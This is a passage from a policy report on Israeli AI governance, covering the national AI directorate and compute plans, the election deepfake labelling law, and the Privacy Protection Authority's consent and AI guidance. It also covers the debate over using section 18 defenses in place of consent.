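The policy's legal standing also remained weak. The minister had promised a government decision to back it, but the institute pointed out that this had not happened, and the Comptroller found the same in 2024. In *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, Sobelman and Genkin (2025), who write for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, examined Israel's place in three international AI rankings. They found that Oxford Insights and Stanford University, which produced two of the rankings, had treated the document as a formally adopted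 national policy. They concluded that this mistake fully explained Israel's apparent improvement in both rankings in 2024.

### From regulation to a race for processors

Sobelman and Genkin were mainly criticising a new and much larger plan. In August 2025 a government committee under Yaakov Nagel, a retired general and professor, concluded that Israel was not as advanced in AI as it should be. It recommended spending 25 billion shekels over five years, including about 18 billion on a state-owned supercomputer with 60,000 processors. One of the plan's goals was for Israel to rank among the top five countries in a global AI index.

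Sobelman and Genkin agreed that Israel needed more computing power but thought the committee was pursuing projects for prestige. Publishing the 2023 policy had raised Israel's ranking even though the government never carried it out. Sobelman and Genkin preferred a shared center for universities, a smaller one for sensitive government data, and private data centers for industry.

In October 2025, the government announced a new National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, similar to what the National Initiative had recommended five years earlier. Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who had commanded a military intelligence unit, heads the directorate. The cabinet approved a national AI programme on 16 June 2026. FDD's *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from a Washington security think tank, lists AI ethics among the four areas Askal planned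 to focus on, along with cybersecurity, deepfakes and AI that interacts with the physical world.

Ethics was less prominent in the detailed plan that Askal presented in August. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* describes AI lessons for schoolchildren, a scheme to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, a tender for a quantum computer, and an intention to buy up to 100,000 processors. The article mentions neither new rules for AI nor the knowledge center. A senior industry source called the plan "a drop in the ocean", and others complained that the directorate was duplicating the Innovation Authority's work on quantum computing.

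Even the directorate's budget is unclear. Globes reports 3 billion shekels for 2026, while The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports 120 million and 20 positions. The smaller sum may cover only setting up the office. In either case, the state now plans to spend far more on AI than it did in 2023, which changes the institute's concern about funding somewhat, but there is little evidence that the people who advise regulators will get much of the money.

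In April 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority, which supports the high-tech industry, asked companies to comment on a draft strategy, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026). The draft opens with the strategic risk that Israel's high-tech industry will lose its leading position.

### AI in government

Since the primer, the government has said more about its own use of AI, mostly about how to increase it. The 2025 programme report proposes joint funding for AI projects in ministries and local authorities, training for public servants, and legal guidelines on responsible use. The report also acknowledges that the state has extra legal duties because of its power over citizens, and that officials might use AI in decisions about permits, benefits and enforcement. This answers part of the institute's objection, but the guidelines would again be soft regulation,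 and the government would be applying them to itself.

The directorate has since made adoption more urgent. In November 2026 it launched an institute to put AI to practical use. The institute will take on about ten national problems a year, such as fourth-grade maths and traffic jams on Highway 6. i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026) reports that staff will identify the main barrier to solving each problem, which may be "regulation, data, technology or process". Askal also called for AI that people can trust, with clear responsibility for its results. Those aims are compatible, but an office that has to get five projects into use within a year will probably notice rules that slow it down before it notices gaps in regulation.

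### Still no general AI law

The Comptroller had urged the two ministries to update their principles, bring them to the government for approval, and consider either a law like the EU's or binding rules for particular sectors. By late 2026 Israel still had no general AI law, and there was no sign that one was close. The Jerusalem Post reports that the directorate wants regulation that creates order without stifling innovation, roughly what the ministries wanted in 2023. The new Knesset, Israel's parliament, has other priorities. The Russian-language news site IsraelInfo reports that the first bills to pass a preliminary vote there, on 18 November, would repeal parts of the previous government's judicial and media reforms.

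The previous Knesset did pass one narrow rule, on faked election material. Before the 2026 election, officials worried that anyone with a phone could fake a picture of a public figure voting for a party, or a notice that the polling stations had closed. Knesset researchers told the committee drafting the election law that the debate abroad had moved from whether to regulate such material to how to do it without harming free speech. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reported in June that the committee's chairman, Simcha Rothman, wanted a narrow definition because breaking the rule would be a criminal offence. Other members wanted a penalty strong enough to make parties comply.

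The Knesset approved the election law in July. The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* reports that, from 26 July, campaigns had to label material they had made with AI or altered digitally in a way that could mislead the public. The sectoral approach allows specific, binding rules like this one, and the law shows that Israel can legislate on AI quickly when politicians see a risk to themselves. For most other uses of AI, companies are still subject to older laws, including the Privacy Protection Law, which the Privacy Protection Authority has begun to interpret for AI in draft guidance.

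## Consent and AI systems: the institute's proposals of 2025

Under Israel's Privacy Protection Law, a company normally needs a person's consent to use personal data in a way that intrudes on that person's privacy. In 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority published two drafts that interpreted this requirement strictly, one on consent in general and one on AI systems. The Israel Tech Policy Institute replied that consent alone cannot protect people in the digital age. At a webinar on 11 May 2025, Dvash proposed that the Authority make more use of the defenses already in the law.

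### A law with one lawful basis

Section 1 of the law forbids anyone to infringe another person's privacy without consent, and section 3 requires that consent to be informed. Under section 11, anyone who asks a person for data must state what it is for, who will receive it, and whether the person is legally obliged to provide it. Public bodies can also rely on statutory powers, which private companies usually lack.

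The EU's GDPR gives companies more options, because consent is only one of its six lawful bases for processing data. A company can also process data to carry out a contract, for example, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. A European online shop can give a customer's address to a courier because delivery is part of the contract. An Israeli shop would probably have to argue that the customer agreed to this by placing the order. That argument is easy to make for a delivery, but much harder when a company wants to train an AI model on records it collected years earlier.

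Amendment 13 left this gap open. Dvash's *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law* (2024) traced the reform back to the Schoffman report on data protection law, submitted in 2007. She wrote that the Knesset had concentrated on enforcement and had still not made the "long-awaited" changes to the substance of the law, including further lawful bases. Ministry of Justice officials said that another amendment, with substantive changes, was at an advanced stage of drafting. But in March 2026 Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), still described Israel as having a strict "consent or authority" model.

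People can now claim up to 10,000 shekels (about $2,700) for certain violations, such as failing to give proper notice, without proving damage. Dvash expected this to encourage lawsuits. In an earlier review of 293 privacy judgments, the institute found that all but one of the plaintiffs asked for compensation without such proof.

She also found rules that made little sense for modern technology. For example, an official organising an awareness day for people with special needs might want to list the participants in a spreadsheet. Because the list counts as a public database, the official has to apply to register it, then wait for approval or for 60 days to pass before entering any data.

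### The Authority's two drafts

The Authority published its draft opinion on consent in February 2025. According to law.co.il's *Israeli Privacy Authority Clarifies Consent Under Privacy Law* (2025), the draft treated the notice in section 11 as the "bare minimum". Companies would have to give more detail where relevant and be able to show that they had informed people sufficiently.

The Authority also wanted consent to be freely given, a condition that the law does not state. It kept this condition in the final opinion, published on 25 February 2026 (Gornitzky, 2026). It reasoned that consent protects people only if they can refuse, so it regards consent as suspect when an employee gives it to an employer, or a customer gives it to a monopoly or an essential service. Eyal Sagi (2026), a lawyer explaining the final opinion to clients, gave the example of a technology company that offers poor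 people a token payment for photographs to train its face recognition software. A company can reduce the suspicion by offering a reasonable alternative, or by no longer demanding data that its service doesn't need.

The Authority's draft guidance on AI systems, dated 28 April 2025, covers any model that stores or processes personal data, during training as well as in use. Where either stage infringes privacy, the developer or user needs a lawful basis for it. The main demands on companies are these:

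- Before they collect data on the basis of consent, they should explain how the system works, which data it uses and where that data comes from. They should cover the risks of each purpose, including training.
- They should tell people that they are dealing with a bot if this could affect their decision to consent.
- For complex or unexpected purposes, they should get more explicit consent, for instance through a separate box that the person has to tick.
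- They should treat a prediction about a particular person as personal data, even if that person never supplied the information.

The last demand matters because people can ask to see and correct their personal data. If a system keeps producing the same false conclusion about someone, the company may have to correct the algorithm as well as the record.

The Authority was also strict about scraping, the automatic copying of data from websites. It accepted that people who post about themselves publicly may have implicitly agreed to some further uses, if the site's terms do not restrict those uses. But it did not think posting normally amounts to consent to the training of complex AI systems whose purposes and risks are still uncertain. A developer could not, for example, take names and pictures from a social network to train face recognition. Website operators would have to take steps against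 unlawful scraping and report it immediately as a serious security incident.

The Authority justified this on the grounds that it is hard to know what an AI system does with personal data. People may not understand what it collects about them or what other data it adds, and even the developer may not be sure how the data will later be used. This uncertainty is a good reason to be careful, but it also makes informed consent harder to obtain, because a longer explanation will not tell people much if the developer cannot predict what the model will do.

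### Do people read what they agree to?

Dima Epstein, who teaches communication and public policy at the Hebrew University, presented social science research at the webinar. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Webinar Summary*, he cited studies in which people clicked "I Agree" without reading the terms, and understood only part of them when they did read them.

Epstein distinguished between privacy among friends and acquaintances and privacy from companies and governments. Most people think mainly about the first, while consent forms usually concern the second. People who knew more about privacy did more to protect themselves from other people, but not from institutions. Another study found that people who knew more were less likely to believe they could protect their privacy and put less effort into doing so.

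These findings are awkward for the Authority, because much of its remedy is to give people more and clearer information. Epstein mentioned other ideas, such as presenting terms graphically or letting trusted professionals decide on people's behalf. He concluded that making individuals responsible for protecting their own data was impractical and unfair. The institute's summary gives no figures for the studies, so the size of the effects is unclear. The studies also don't show that companies would make better decisions if they didn't have to ask for consent.

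Dan Or-Hof, a lawyer whose firm advises companies on privacy, objected that the Authority appeared not to have assessed what its demands would cost small and medium-sized businesses, or whether they would make people better informed. Companies were already preparing for Amendment 13 in a difficult economy.

He also thought the draft left companies unsure what it required. The Authority wanted fuller notice "in certain cases" but did not say clearly which. It warned against "dark tactics", designs that manipulate people into agreeing, but gave no detailed guidance on how to avoid them. "Free will" was a philosophical term taken from labor court rulings on employees. The legislature had defined consent in 1981, added the word "informed" in 2007 and revisited the definitions in Amendment 13, but had never added free will.

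Amit Ashkenazi, the moderator, found it unclear what fine would apply to a company that ignored the opinion. Sagi later suggested that if the consent a company obtained is invalid because it told people too little, the company may be using unlawfully collected data. The fine for that is based on four or eight shekels for every person in the database, which would come to four or eight million shekels for a bank with a million customers.

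The final opinion is in some respects milder than Or-Hof feared. Someone who keeps browsing a website after seeing the necessary information has usually given implied consent, if the use of the data is reasonably connected to the service. The Authority recommends that companies look favourably on requests to withdraw consent, but accepts several reasons for refusing, including technical impossibility. Sagi thinks a company could probably also refuse once it has used the data to train a model.

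### Dvash's five questions

Dvash agreed that the law needed a more practical interpretation. Israeli law combines an older protection against invasions of privacy with rules on databases, and she argued that the Authority was applying only some of the older part to data. If it used section 3, on consent, it also had to use section 18, which protects some people who infringe privacy in good faith. Its defenses cover people who act under a legal duty or to protect a legitimate personal interest, as well as some infringements in the public interest. Sagi compares these defenses to several of the GDPR's lawful bases.

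Her proposal has five questions about whether a company needs consent, followed by three tests. Suppose a bank wants to train a fraud-detection model on three years of customers' card payments. The example and the answers below were invented for this report.

1. Does the use of the data infringe privacy at all? Not all processing does. One kind of infringement is to use information about people's private affairs for a purpose other than the one for which they gave it. The bank could say that customers gave it their data to run their accounts, and that this includes keeping the accounts safe. If a court might disagree about training a model, the bank should go on to the next question.
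2. Is the purpose ancillary to the original one? Fraud detection is closely connected to running an account. Using the same records to decide which customers to offer a loan is not.
3. Is there a defense under section 18? Fraud costs both the bank and its customers money, so the bank can point to a legitimate interest.
4. Is there a reasonable alternative? Dvash took this question from section 20(a). The bank could ask for consent, but fraudsters would be especially likely to refuse. It could also remove names and account numbers before training. A government team that Sagi quotes wanted such measures to count in favour of a developer who relies on section 18.
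5. Is the harm proportionate? Under section 20(b), the law presumes bad faith if someone knowingly infringes privacy more than was reasonably necessary. The model may need the time, place and amount of each payment, but it probably doesn't need the personal messages that customers attach to transfers.

The three tests can still favour requiring consent. They concern who the person is, what uses of the data that person would reasonably expect, and whether someone who objects has a real alternative. Dvash did not intend the list to be complete. The first test might protect customers who are minors. The second favours the bank, since most customers expect it to look out for fraud.

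The third test is harder to apply. A customer who objects might have to close the account and then find that every other bank trains a similar model. This could be a reason to require consent, because the customer has no other protection, or a reason not to ask for it, because nobody in that position can freely refuse. It is unclear from the institute's summary which Dvash meant.

On balance, the bank could probably train the model without asking for consent, but would need consent to use the records to sell loans. This seems better than asking a million people to accept a consent form that few will read.

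### The risk in a broad defense

Companies might rely on section 18 whenever consent was inconvenient. The company would be the first to answer Dvash's questions, and it has an obvious reason to find its own interests legitimate. A customer might never learn that the company had used their data, and one who objected might have to sue.

Or-Hof's version would partly reduce this danger, because he wanted the Authority to publish a list of legitimate uses. But besides fraud prevention and cybersecurity, his examples included "ongoing communication with a customer", which a company could stretch to cover a good deal of marketing. He also thought such uses should not require detailed individual disclosure. People would have less control than under Dvash's proposal, which at least takes into account what they expect and whether they have an alternative.

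The Authority accepts that section 18 can apply to data, but on narrower terms. Its final opinion on consent requires anyone who relies on the defenses in section 18(2) to explain why they could not obtain consent in the circumstances. The invented bank would struggle to do this because it can message every customer. In the AI draft, the Authority added that the burden of proof would be heavier for systems that pose a high risk to privacy. The bank might do better to rely on consent, which the Authority says may be valid even when people have no practical alternative, as long as the data is necessary for a service they asked for.

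The Israel Democracy Institute (2025), a research institute in Jerusalem, raised a more basic legal objection in its opinion on the AI draft. It argued that section 18 provides no lawful basis. A company can plead a defense in criminal, civil or administrative proceedings, but should not plan its data processing around one. On this view, the bank would have to train its model before finding out whether it was allowed to.

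The Israel Democracy Institute wanted the Knesset to add other lawful bases, and had proposed this without success. That failure weakens Or-Hof's argument, because he objected to the free will requirement on the grounds that the legislature had never adopted it, yet he wanted the Authority to use section 18 to create a legitimate interest basis, which the legislature had not adopted either.

This criticism applies less to Dvash's position, because she presented "creative interpretation" as a way to cope with the lack of suitable legislation. FPF Israel's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) likewise describes consent as the only anchor for lawful processing in Israeli law, and says the law should recognise additional grounds. Her reading is a reasonable stopgap, but a company that followed it would be taking a legal risk until a court or the Authority accepted it. Sagi advises clients who cannot realistically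 get consent to document their legitimate interest and the proportionality of the use, preferably in advance.

### Responses to the AI draft

The Israel Tech Policy Institute submitted written comments on both drafts. In its comments on consent, the institute proposed the alternative reading of the law that Dvash presented at the webinar.

The Israel Democracy Institute's opinion on the AI draft, by Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, covered much more than section 18. They criticised the Authority for treating very different systems alike. Software that forecasts a shop's stock poses much less risk than a program that decides which hospital patients to treat first, and training a model raises different questions from using it. They also doubted that every inference is personal data, or that a statistical model is a "database" under the law. A model that contains only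 general patterns might therefore fall outside some of the rules.

Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler's strongest criticism concerned the Authority's powers. Section 11, which the Knesset had just amended, does not require companies to explain how an AI system works or what risks it creates. The Authority demanded both, based partly on its own earlier documents, including the consent opinion, which was still a draft. They concluded that the Authority was trying to change the law without legislation. Dvash's proposal carries some of the same risk, since it also asks the Authority to fill a gap that the Knesset left, though in a way that would be easier for companies.

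The institute was less convincing on scraping. It wrote that the Authority was in effect abolishing implied consent, but the draft still allows such consent for some uses of public posts. The institute's practical concern is more serious. If developers avoid Israeli data, global models may represent Israelis badly, and social networks may gain more exclusive control over what their users post. The Authority would have to weigh this against the interests of people who never expected their photographs to be used to train a face recognition system.

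The AI guidance does not appear to have become final by late 2026. Chambers still called it a draft in March, more than ten months after its publication. But even a draft can affect what companies do. EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025) describes it as the intended basis for future enforcement, and Chambers reports that officials have said they will enforce the Authority's guidance as if it were statute.

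In July 2026 the Authority published recommendations on AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with some independence. This time the advice on protecting privacy is for members of the public who use agents for personal purposes. Epstein thought the law already burdened individuals too much.
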